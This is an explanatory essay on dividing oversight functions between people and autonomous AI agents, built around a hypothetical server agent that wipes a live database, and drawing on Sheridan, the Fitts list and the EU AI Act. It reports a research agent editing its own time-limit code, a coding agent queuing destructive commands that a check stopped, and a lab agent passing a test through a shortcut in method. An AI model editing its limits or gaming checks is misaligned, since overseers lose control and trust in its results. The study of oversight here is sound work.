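# Which oversight functions humans must retain over autonomous AI systems

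## What is divided between people and autonomous systems

Human oversight of an autonomous system means setting its limits, watching it, stopping it, correcting it and answering for what it does. Researchers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have studied for decades how tasks should be divided between people and machines, a problem they call function allocation. AI agents have made this problem pressing again. Most are language models connected to software tools, and they run code, change files and operate other programs without waiting for instructions at each step.

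### A server, an old record and an approval

A hypothetical company sells through its own website and uses a software agent to maintain its servers. The agent's inventory lists db-1 as the main order database and db-2 as its standby copy. Last week an engineer moved the live orders to db-2, but nobody updated the inventory. The engineer left db-1 running with the old data and planned to retire db-1 later.

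On Tuesday night the disk on db-2 fills up. The procedure for a standby with a full disk is to take the machine offline, wipe it and copy the data back from db-1. The engineer on call gets a request that reads "rebuild standby db-2" and approves it, as she has approved dozens like it. The agent carries out every step correctly, and by morning a week of orders is gone.

The agent's job was to rebuild db-2. Supervising it involved other tasks: deciding whether the agent may wipe disks at all, keeping its inventory current, noticing a rebuild on the wrong machine, halting it, and explaining the loss to customers. Each of these is an oversight function, a task of supervising the system rather than doing its work (the next section lists them). Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, between a "task layer" and an "oversight layer". They add that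 the humans in each layer are represented by role, not as individuals. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also overrides its errors has a role in both layers.

This definition does not require a human to perform an oversight function. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which its coding agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units that run software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, so a machine performed the oversight function of stopping a destructive command.

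The invented company could truthfully say that it had a human in the loop, meaning that a person could approve or stop what the machine did. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) object that the phrase implies a workflow is accountable just because a person has been placed in it. The phrase doesn't specify what that person should check or with what information. The engineer on call could veto the plan, but the text of the request came from the same outdated inventory as the plan. Her colleague who had moved the orders knew better, but nobody asked him, and nobody was responsible for keeping the inventory current.

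Adding people does not necessarily solve the problem either. When Gaube and colleagues used their template to document oversight of a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers. Overseers can also lack time. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, recounts an American drone strike in Afghanistan in August 2021. An algorithm had tagged a car as a likely suicide bomber. The operator reportedly had a doubt, could not resolve it in the short time allowed, and authorised a strike that killed a family.

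Something similar to the server case happened at Amazon in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report of four high-severity incidents on the retail website in one week. Amazon replied that only one involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company attributed the incident to user error unrelated to AI, and said its systems had allowed the error to spread further than it should have. The error reached the live system even though the tool's advice went through an engineer first.

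### The terms, with the server agent as the example

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, define autonomy narrowly, as sustained goal-directed control in which a system selects and revises actions under delegated authority. The server agent is autonomous by this definition because it chose the machine, the procedure and the time itself, whereas a script that rebuilds db-2 every Tuesday is not. Passi and Singh draw a similar distinction between delegating an action and delegating discretion, the judgement about how to carry out a task.

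Authority is the power to make an action happen or to prevent it. The agent had authority to wipe db-2 because its credentials allowed it to, and the engineer on call had authority to refuse. Zhu and Cai stress that authority is independent of competence, so a weak model can hold broad credentials and a strong one may have no power to act. Written instructions alone do not limit authority. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit in testing, it tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

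A system's world model is its set of assumptions about its surroundings, whether learned, programmed in or supplied by a sensor. (Zhu and Cai, like many AI researchers, instead use the term for a learned simulation of an environment.) The server agent's world model includes the inventory line that lists db-2 as a standby. The context gap is the difference between the situation a system assumes and its actual situation. Here, the gap came from that single line, which was a week old.

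Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Woods (2025), in slides for a safety seminar, applies the warning to today's AI agents, saying that such a system does what would be right in a world other than the one it is in. Flight software did this in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes when it acted on false sensor readings. Such an error is hard to detect from within the system. The server agent's log would show a full disk, the matching procedure and a clean rebuild, with no failed step for anyone to investigate.

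The term "observability" comes from research on teams of people and machines. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) credits Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson with a list of eight traits of a good machine partner, including observability, which means making one's own state and intentions transparent. For a supervisor, it is how easily she can tell what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The request to rebuild db-2 stated the action but omitted the premise that explained it. Adding "listed as standby, last confirmed nine days ago" might have been enough to make the engineer check.

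Directability is how easily a supervisor can change what a system is doing while it runs. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey that draws on Johnson's research, places it on a spectrum from infrequent or coarse control to continuous and fine control. If the engineer had become suspicious halfway through, a button that kills the agent would have left db-2 offline and perhaps half erased. The orders would have been saved if the engineer could have paused the agent before the wipe, corrected the role of db-2 and let the agent plan again. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the risk of a half-erased disk is one reason to agree with them.

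### Three reasons for keeping a function human

A company might reserve an oversight function for people because they do it better than a machine, because a person must be accountable for it, or because nobody can yet show that a machine does it reliably. These reasons are often confused because more than one can apply to the same function.

The oldest argument for dividing functions between people and machines is based on ability. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* argues that people read context and machines do not, so designers should assign tasks that need a sense of context to people and automatable tasks to machines. The column predates the current generation of agents, and its flat claim that machines cannot read context is too strong for them. The server case also points to a weakness that progress in AI would not remove. The engineer on call approved the rebuild, which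 the engineer who moved the orders would have stopped at once. Only people with the relevant knowledge have the advantage in ability, so a plan that assigns a function to "a human" can easily assign it to the wrong person.

People remain accountable even when the machine improves. Someone has to tell the customers what happened to their orders, decide what the company owes them and change the arrangement that failed. Zhu and Cai point out that the people a system affects may never have delegated anything to it, and need their own ways to be notified, contest outcomes and seek a remedy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems, as Gaube and colleagues note.

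However, a company that needs someone to be accountable may simply name a person to approve the system's actions. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for people in that position, who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. The engineer on call is a fair example. The need for accountability is no particular reason to have her approve rebuilds one at a time. The manager who decided that the agent may wipe disks could answer for the loss just as well, and arguably better, since he had time to think about it.

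Lack of evidence is a reason to delay delegation even when the machine may already perform better than a person. Zhu and Cai propose a rule of "justified delegation", under which people widen what a system may do only where evidence supports the provenance of its actions, the bounds on its authority, its detection of failures, safe recovery and workable human control. They offer the rule as a heuristic, not a measured law. In the research and specifications they review, new ways for agents to act are better documented than reliable completion, recovery or independent checking. They also insist that a result belongs to the whole configured system, which includes the model, its surrounding software, its environment and whoever delegated the task. For the server agent, this means that a hundred clean rebuilds before the move are evidence only about the old environment.

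### How each reason can expire

The argument that people should keep an oversight function because they do it better fails once a fair comparison favors the machine. This may already have happened with approving a coding agent's actions. Until August 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to approve each action by default. By then Anthropic had a research vendor's study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

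Anthropic sells the product. The testers were also not guarding their own code, and people with something to lose might do better, but the gap is large enough that I would be surprised if they closed it entirely.

 

(Correction: the last sentence should read "The gap is so large that this is unlikely to close it entirely.")

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure because classifier-based checks do not eliminate risk. This reason rests on evidence, so it holds even though the argument from ability no longer does. The study also tested commands that were visibly dangerous, whereas wiping db-2 was dangerous only because of a fact missing from the inventory. An automated check reading the same inventory would probably have approved it too.

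Accountability stops being a reason to keep a person involved when a law, a contract or an institution changes who may answer for what. For example, the company could accept liability in advance for all rebuilds of standby servers, and then no individual would need to sign for each one. Testing cannot make that change, though it can supply missing evidence, which is needed again whenever the model, its tools or its surroundings change.

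Unless a company writes down the reason for a rule such as "a human approves rebuilds", it has no way to tell which event should lead it to revisit the rule.

### What agents do unsupervised in late 2026

Agents now do a large amount of work without anyone watching each step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

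The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed alone. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but on 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These are one company's internal measurements, but they give little support to a single rule for everything an agent does.

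Where agents work more hours than people, a person who approved every step would soon be the bottleneck, and Passi and Singh note that such review removes much of an agent's practical value. Users had begun to give up step-by-step approval before any default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), with data from late 2025 and early 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have swapped one oversight function for another, approving less and intervening more. Where approval prompts remained, users accepted 97% of them.

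### The order of the procedure

A designer dividing oversight between people and machines first lists the oversight functions the system needs, then makes an initial division by comparing what each does well. Fixed divisions tend to fail when the situation changes, so the designer next asks whether the system can detect when its information is out of date. The answer helps determine which actions should wait for a human decision. The designer then checks that people can do the work left to them, decides how much of the monitoring other AI systems can take over, and assigns authority for each function, along with a date or event that will trigger a review of the division.

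## Listing the oversight functions

"Oversight of the server agent" is too broad to assign to anyone, because it covers tasks that need different knowledge and come up at different times. The designer has to separate these tasks first. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, did this for automatic machinery in the 1980s. His list is still a good starting point, although it needs additions for systems that make their own plans.

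### From operating a machine to supervising it

In supervisory control, a person instructs a computer, and the computer runs a process through its own sensors and actuators. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop of nine experts on the subject, with examples from power plants, aircraft and military command systems. Sheridan and Hennessy admitted that the field knew little about how best to divide functions between people and computers.

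Sheridan published several versions of the supervisor's roles. Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御における人の役割* (a lecture note on the human role in supervisory control), explains the 1992 version, which has five:

- **Planning** is deciding what to do and how. At the online shop, someone wrote the procedure for a standby server with a full disk.
- **Teaching** is giving the plan to the computer. The server agent received a procedure, an inventory and credentials.
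- **Monitoring** is watching whether the computer does the work properly and on schedule, and whether anything abnormal happens.
- **Intervening** is ending automatic control, either because the computer has reached the goal or because something has gone wrong. After a fault the person normally takes over by hand, but she may give the computer a new goal instead.
- **Learning** is recording what happened for the next time the task comes up.

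The roles form loops. A supervisor who notices something odd looks again to find out what it is, and she may overlook the important sign or misread it. After she intervenes, she has to plan and teach again, and a wrong diagnosis will spoil the new plan. Other versions of the list include these steps separately. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) includes discovering that the machine has failed or finished, and *Automation*, an undated essay by Sheridan, includes diagnosing problems.

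The list needs two changes to fit the server agent, and the first concerns planning. Sheridan and Hennessy held that the human supervisor must always be able to set subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to a goal. The server agent sets its own subgoals. People can still set the overall goal and, as a separate decision, limit how the agent may pursue it.

The other change concerns monitoring. Discovery and diagnosis both begin when something looks wrong, and on Tuesday night nothing did. Sheridan's 1984 report addresses this problem with a concept he calls calibration. He first defines a model's knowledge as how specific its beliefs are, whether or not they are true. He measures it as the entropy (uncertainty) of having no expectation minus the entropy of the model's expectation. If db-2 could be either a standby or live, having no expectation means 1 bit of entropy. The inventory lists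 db-2 as a standby without qualification, which leaves zero entropy, so the inventory's knowledge is 1 bit, the maximum.

Calibration is how well a model matches the truth, or another model. One of Sheridan's measures of the mismatch is relative entropy:

C = Σ q log₂(q/p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each possibility, and q is the probability in the reference, in this case the truth. Since db-2 is live, q is 1 for "live" while the inventory's p is 0, so C is infinite. An inventory that assigned "live" a 10% probability would have had less knowledge (about 0.53 bits) but a finite mismatch of about 3.3 bits. Sheridan adds that once a model assigns a possibility zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise it through Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities. A plain inventory has no field for doubt, so somebody has to compare it with an outside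 source. That comparison needs to be listed separately from watching what the agent does.

### What the law requires an overseer to be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the side of the person. Providers of high-risk systems must deliver them in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, these are:

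- to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

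The first three functions concern understanding, although public discussion tends to focus on the kill button. The wording on the button is stricter than it looks, since a button that left db-2 half erased would not meet it. Nobody can reverse a completed wipe, so the overseer has to use her power to override before the wipe begins.

People need to be aware of automation bias to do other tasks well, but a company cannot schedule that awareness as a separate task. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the difficulty of legally enforcing this awareness and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Act sets a more concrete requirement for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless the law considers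 this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

Article 14 does not cover choosing the system's goal, compensating people the system harms, or explaining failures to them. This is not a defect in the law, because other chapters of the Act deal with serious incidents and remedies. But a company that copied its list of oversight functions from Article 14 alone would miss these three.

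As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk requirements without changing the article's wording, citing late technical standards and national arrangements. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The planned European standard on transparency and human oversight was at an early stage this spring. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists it as *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) and records approval of a new project in March. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

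Annex III covers areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, so an online shop's server agent would probably fall outside it. For companies it does cover, Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises draft Commission guidelines under which human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. The guidelines would also treat linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as a single system.

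### Correct results from wrong methods

An overseer can have all five abilities and still not know what to look at. In their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh observed experts trying to find out whether an agent had done a job properly. Researchers there test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with an unusually large amount of labelled data to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut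 only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right front legs. These alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines don't move in opposite phase, something is wrong. He could see this without reading the agent's code. However, the plot can miss smaller errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible. The designer of a check like this has to know which assumptions it tests.

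The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to fill the gaps, which exposed its wrong assumptions. Full instructions took the scientists time to write and might have given away the solution. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse version but, to the lead researcher's surprise, used more computation with the full one. Giving an agent the facts it needs takes time and effort, so somebody has to be assigned to do it.

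These cases come from one laboratory that builds tests for agents, and we can't judge from them how common such failures are. They show that reviewing results is a different task from reviewing methods, since a reviewer who checked only the results would have approved the work on the flies' speed.

From their research, Passi and Singh list four components of effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over how it works and intervention when it fails. They also list three practices: steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards. I would not assign either list to staff directly, because the components are mostly conditions that a task depends on and the practices are mostly times at which people do it. Together they suggest that a designer should write down, beside each function, what the person doing it has to know and how long she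 has.

### Oversight beyond a single run

The engineer on call sees one request at a time, while other people see the agent's work over months and can do things that she can't. Gaube and colleagues' framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, includes both. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned and trained people for the role. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

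Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, a designer notices the tool's accuracy drifting over many patients and retrains it. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering retraining on the basis of patient reports. People in each layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, but their interventions differ. At the online shop, an engineer might stop one rebuild, while her manager might withdraw the agent's permission to rebuild anything.

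This makes changing the system part of oversight, much as Sheridan's learning role does. But the definition starts with a system that already has a task, so Sheridan's planning role is still needed to cover the choice of goal.

### An inventory for the server agent

The table below merges the four accounts into eleven functions. Two tasks get separate rows if they need different information or leave different amounts of time to act. Stopping the agent and taking over from it are separate because the engineer can stop a rebuild without knowing how to free space on a live database, but she needs to know that to finish the job.

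Sheridan's planning splits into setting the goal and setting limits, and his monitoring splits into watching actions and checking assumptions. His teaching becomes supplying facts, and his intervention includes approving, stopping and taking over. Diagnosis has no row of its own because several functions need it. Someone taking over needs a diagnosis within minutes, and someone changing the system needs one within days. Repairing harm and answering for results are additions to the lists, which mostly cover preventing or correcting failures.

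| Function | Information needed | Time available | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | What the shop needs from its databases, and that keeping orders matters more than a tidy standby | Weeks, before the agent starts work | The agent clears full disks whatever is on them |
| Set limits | Which actions are irreversible and which machines may hold the only copy of something | Days, before anyone issues credentials | The agent can wipe any database server |
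| Supply facts | Which machine now holds the live orders | From the move until the agent next plans work on either machine; here, about a week | The agent plans from the old inventory |
| Approve or refuse an action | What the action will destroy, and the evidence that db-2 is a standby | Minutes or hours, if the agent waits | A mistaken plan goes ahead without a challenge |
| Watch actions | Each command, the machine it affects and the next step | Seconds or minutes during the run; longer for a later review | Nobody sees the wipe begin, or a bad shortcut in an earlier job |
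| Check assumptions | The time of the newest order on each machine, or word from the engineer who moved them | Any time from the move until the wipe | Every step is correct and the orders are lost |
| Stop the agent | The current step, and where it can halt safely | Seconds or minutes, before the wipe | The agent finishes the wrong job |
| Take over | What state the agent left db-2 in, and how to free space on a live database | Minutes or hours, while the shop cannot take orders | The orders survive but db-2 stays offline |
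| Repair harm | Which orders are missing, and what payment records and confirmation emails still show | Hours or days, before deliveries are late | Customers have paid for goods that never arrive |
| Change the system | How the old record got into the plan, and which other records have the same weakness | Before the next rebuild | The next database move can cause the same loss |
| Answer for results | Who allowed the agent to wipe disks and why, and what each customer lost | Days or weeks | Customers get no explanation and have nobody to hold to a remedy |

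The times are estimates for this invented case, and a real company would have to measure its own. Supplying facts was the function that required people to find out the least. The engineer who moved the orders already knew which machine was live, and he had about a week to correct one line. By Tuesday night, the engineer on call had much less time and would have had to find out which machine was live herself.

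Checking assumptions would also have taken little effort. If db-2 were a standby, its newest order should be about as recent as the newest one on db-1, but db-1's newest order was a week old. Like the plot of the fly's legs, this comparison tests what the agent believes against something other than its own records.

### Lists that contain only approval and stopping

Companies often list only approval and stopping, probably because designers can add a visible control for each. Passi and Singh found this imbalance in the agent systems they observed, where builders emphasised intervention, and at times control, over knowledge and observation. They point out that a confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

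Approval and stopping come late in the sequence and depend on functions that other people should already have performed. The online shop had an approver, and a second one reading the same request would have added little. An emergency stop would have helped only if someone had a reason to press it before the wipe. For the same money, the company could have required engineers to update the inventory before closing any job that moves a database.

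Approval also does nothing about harm that has already happened. If the company has not decided who can reconstruct missing orders, its staff will have to work that out while customers wait. They may also find that nobody kept the records they need.

### Functions without the knowledge they depend on

A longer list of functions can also fail, because writing "an engineer monitors the agent" doesn't establish that the engineer can do so. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into three questions: whether the right information is available, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether she can interpret it. For intervention, they ask whether she is able to act and whether the action is feasible in the situation.

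In the check on db-2's role, the times of the newest orders existed on both machines but were not in the request, so the engineer could not see them where she made her decision. Adding them to a long log might not have helped her detect the problem. Passi and Singh describe a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. A person could read all of it afterwards, but could hardly do so while deciding whether to approve the next step.

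Even with the two times side by side, the engineer would have to know that a standby should be nearly as current as the main database. She would also need permission to refuse the rebuild and a way to reach someone who knew about the move. If refusing meant waking a manager at three in the morning, she might reasonably hesitate to do that over what looked like a routine request.

Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor way to fill these gaps. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In the server case, even an accurate account would only have repeated the inventory's error.

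To be usable, an entry in the inventory must name the evidence, its source and when it is needed. "Check that db-2 is a standby" is too vague. "Before any wipe, compare the newest order on both machines, and stop if the machine to be wiped has the newer one" is specific enough to assign and test. This wording also leaves open who should do the check, and a short script might do it better than a tired engineer.

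## Making a first division by comparing abilities

Before a wipe, a person or a machine has to compare the newest orders on db-1 and db-2. The oldest way to choose between person and machine is to ask which is better at that kind of work. If the designer makes this choice before the system runs and doesn't change it during operation, it is called a static allocation. Psychologists working on air traffic control proposed the best-known method in 1951, and engineers still use versions of it.

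### The Fitts list

The US Air Navigation Development Board paid for a study of what people should do in the new air traffic control system it was planning. Ten psychologists wrote the study, and Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited it. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better. The last column of the table shows how well each statement holds for the AI systems of late 2026.

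| Better in 1951 | Ability | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | No longer true in general; some sensors register single photons |
| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Machines match or beat people at many recognition tasks |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | Partly true; agents also make and revise plans, but often fail on long tasks |
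| People | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Partly true; models hold more general knowledge, but people know recent local facts that nobody wrote down |
| People | Reasoning inductively | No longer true in general; machine learning is induction from data |
| People | Exercising judgement | Partly true; it depends on the task and on who has the facts |
| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Still true |
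| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | True of scripts; a language model may treat the same case differently on two occasions |
| Machines | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely | True of ordinary computer memory; an agent may carry a false statement through a whole session |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | Still true, most reliably when an agent runs code |
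| Machines | Doing many different things at once | Still true; a company can also run many copies of an agent |

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) describes the rule engineers drew from the list, which was to automate whatever machines do better and assign everything else to people. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful, writing that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build and that some of their own statements were little better than informed opinion.

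Jordan, an early critic, reduced the list in 1963 to a contrast between people, who are flexible but inconsistent, and machines, which are consistent but inflexible. An AI agent fits neither description. It improvises, and it may also handle the same request differently from one night to the next. For each function, a designer can now compare at least a person, an agent and a plain script.

Judgement is the hardest entry to assess. Fitts and colleagues explain it as drawing on past experiences that resemble the present situation but don't quite match it. A language model trained on accounts of many database failures can do much of this. On Tuesday night, the server agent and the engineer on call were missing the same fact about db-2.

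The same chapter contains a less famous rule for dividing work among people, which suits the server case better than the list does. Other things being equal, the best-informed person should make the decision, close to where the information originates. Pilots make decisions about their own flight because they know their fuel and icing, while controllers plan the flow of traffic because they can see it over a wide area. By this rule, the engineer who moved the orders should have made the final decision about wiping db-2.

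Fitts and colleagues also urged great caution about assuming that a person can watch a system that runs itself and take over in an emergency. Whoever takes over needs to understand the current air traffic and what happened shortly before, but long periods of inactive watching make people bored and inattentive. They suggested that machines should monitor people instead. For example, equipment could prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. They expected disagreement over this and proposed testing it. On the same principle, a script could stop both the engineer and the agent from wiping whichever database holds the newest order.

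### Why engineers still use the list

In 1962 Fitts himself wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to list what humans and machines each do better, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He also argued there that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function well enough to model it, engineers can presumably build a machine that performs it as well or better. On that view, an entry in the human column only records what psychologists cannot yet explain. Machine learning has made those entries even less secure, because engineers can now train a machine to do a task without understanding how people do it.

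De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory of which functions designers automate. They argue that it meets six criteria for such theories: its assumptions are plausible, it agrees with what psychologists know, people can understand it, it is simple, it describes existing systems well, and it generalises to new ones. They concede that it leaves out job satisfaction, cost, safety and much else, but they argue that models with more factors tend to apply to fewer situations. One example is a model that uses the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long a car should wait between messages to its driver. They question whether its estimates hold outside a laboratory.

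Other critics object that comparing humans and machines task by task is a mistake from the start, because a new machine changes the human work around it. De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of human-machine cooperation don't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function. This is a fair reply for a first draft of a design, since an engineer needs a starting point.

However, the list describes practice less accurately than it did in 2011. Designers then mostly gave routine work to machines and left diagnosis and planning to operators. Companies that use coding agents often do the reverse, letting the agent diagnose and plan while a person answers dozens of similar approval prompts. Answering these prompts is routine work, which the list assigns to machines. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports that assignment, since its automated check stopped far more of the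 dangerous commands than the testers did. The rule can still be useful if the designer replaces the 1951 entries with current measurements.

### Scoring a function

Comparing abilities is one of three kinds of static allocation that Abbass (2019) takes from Rouse and Rouse in *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*. Comparison allocation gives each function to the human or the machine, whichever performs it better. Leftover allocation automates everything a machine can do and leaves people the rest. Economic allocation automates a function only where doing so is cost-effective.

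These methods can assign the same function differently. One example is updating the server inventory after a database move. The engineer who made the move knows exactly what changed, so a comparison of abilities might favour him. Leftover allocation would automate the update, because a script could read the website's settings to find which database receives new orders. If the company moves a database only once every two years, writing and maintaining that script might cost more than it saves, in which case the economic method would assign the job to the engineer.

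Abbass objects that all three methods treat people as if they were machines. The methods can leave people with dull jobs, and they let the designer decide without asking the operator. They also assume that the person or machine that suits a function at the start will suit it throughout.

A comparison that only names a winner has a further gap, because both candidates may be bad. Harold Price, a human factors specialist, addressed this in 1985 with a chart that has human performance on one axis and machine performance on the other, each running from unsatisfactory to excellent. A designer scores both candidates for a function and finds where the point falls:

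- If both are unsatisfactory, the designer has to change the function or the system around it.
- If only one is unsatisfactory, the other gets the function.
- If both are acceptable and one is clearly better, the better one normally gets it.
- If both are acceptable and about equal, other considerations decide, such as cost or the need to keep the operator involved.

In the server case, the function is approving the rebuild. The engineer on call and an automated check both score badly when they have only the original request and the inventory. Moving the function from one to the other would not help, so the company has to change the request. If the request included the newest order times from both machines, the engineer and the check might both score well.

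The designer has to score a particular person, given the information and time that person will have. The engineer who moved the orders would have scored well even on the original request.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission formally reviews how an applicant for a reactor licence has divided functions between people and automatic systems, using section 4 of a guide called NUREG-0711. The applicant first identifies the functions the plant needs to remain safe, in a functional requirements analysis. For each main function, the applicant states its purpose and which readings show that the plant needs it, that it is working and that it can stop. The applicant then assigns the functions to people, automatic systems or a combination, and documents the reasons. The assignment must include the human work that automation creates, such as monitoring the automatic functions, detecting their failures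 and taking over.

A server company could use this almost unchanged. If the company had asked which readings show that a rebuild is needed, somebody would have had to write "a full disk on a machine that is receiving no new orders" instead of just "a standby with a full disk", as the existing procedure said.

The current revision of NUREG-0711 dates from 2012, but its main technical basis for allocation is from 1983. Regulatory staff recently reviewed the later research to see whether it justifies an update. As part of that review, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, found that most of the field uses levels of automation to describe how work is divided.

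### Levels and stages of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, where a person and a computer can share control in many ways, and proposed ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the version that later became standard.

| Level | What the computer does | The server agent, with a full disk on db-2 |
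|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The engineer finds the problem and fixes it herself |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every way to free space |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the three best |
| 4 | Recommends one option | It recommends a rebuild, and the engineer does the work |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves | It rebuilds db-2 after she approves |
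| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It rebuilds db-2 in ten minutes unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It rebuilds db-2 and sends her a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It rebuilds db-2, and she can look up what it did |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | It reports only the rebuilds it considers unusual |
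| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It rebuilds db-2 without telling her or accepting an objection |

The agent in the example worked at level 5, which may sound more cautious than it was because a single number doesn't show how much the agent did before it asked. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer chooses a level for each stage.

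Slides from NASA illustrate the idea with a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. When the system assesses the situation with a low level of automation, it displays all nearby traffic. At a high level, it displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. In the decision stage, a system with low automation offers the pilot possible responses, while one with high automation commands the pilot to climb.

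The server agent's level of automation varied by function. It gathered the information by itself, from a disk reading and the inventory, and concluded that db-2 was a standby with a full disk. Only the choice of action was at level 5, and after the engineer approved it, the agent carried out the rebuild alone. Like the collision display with one aircraft on it, the request she received showed only what the system had selected, but in this case the selection was wrong.

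A designer using the model first picks a provisional level for each stage and asks how it would affect the people involved. Parasuraman and colleagues give four primary criteria: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The designer adjusts the levels, then considers secondary criteria such as how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and repeats the process if the levels change.

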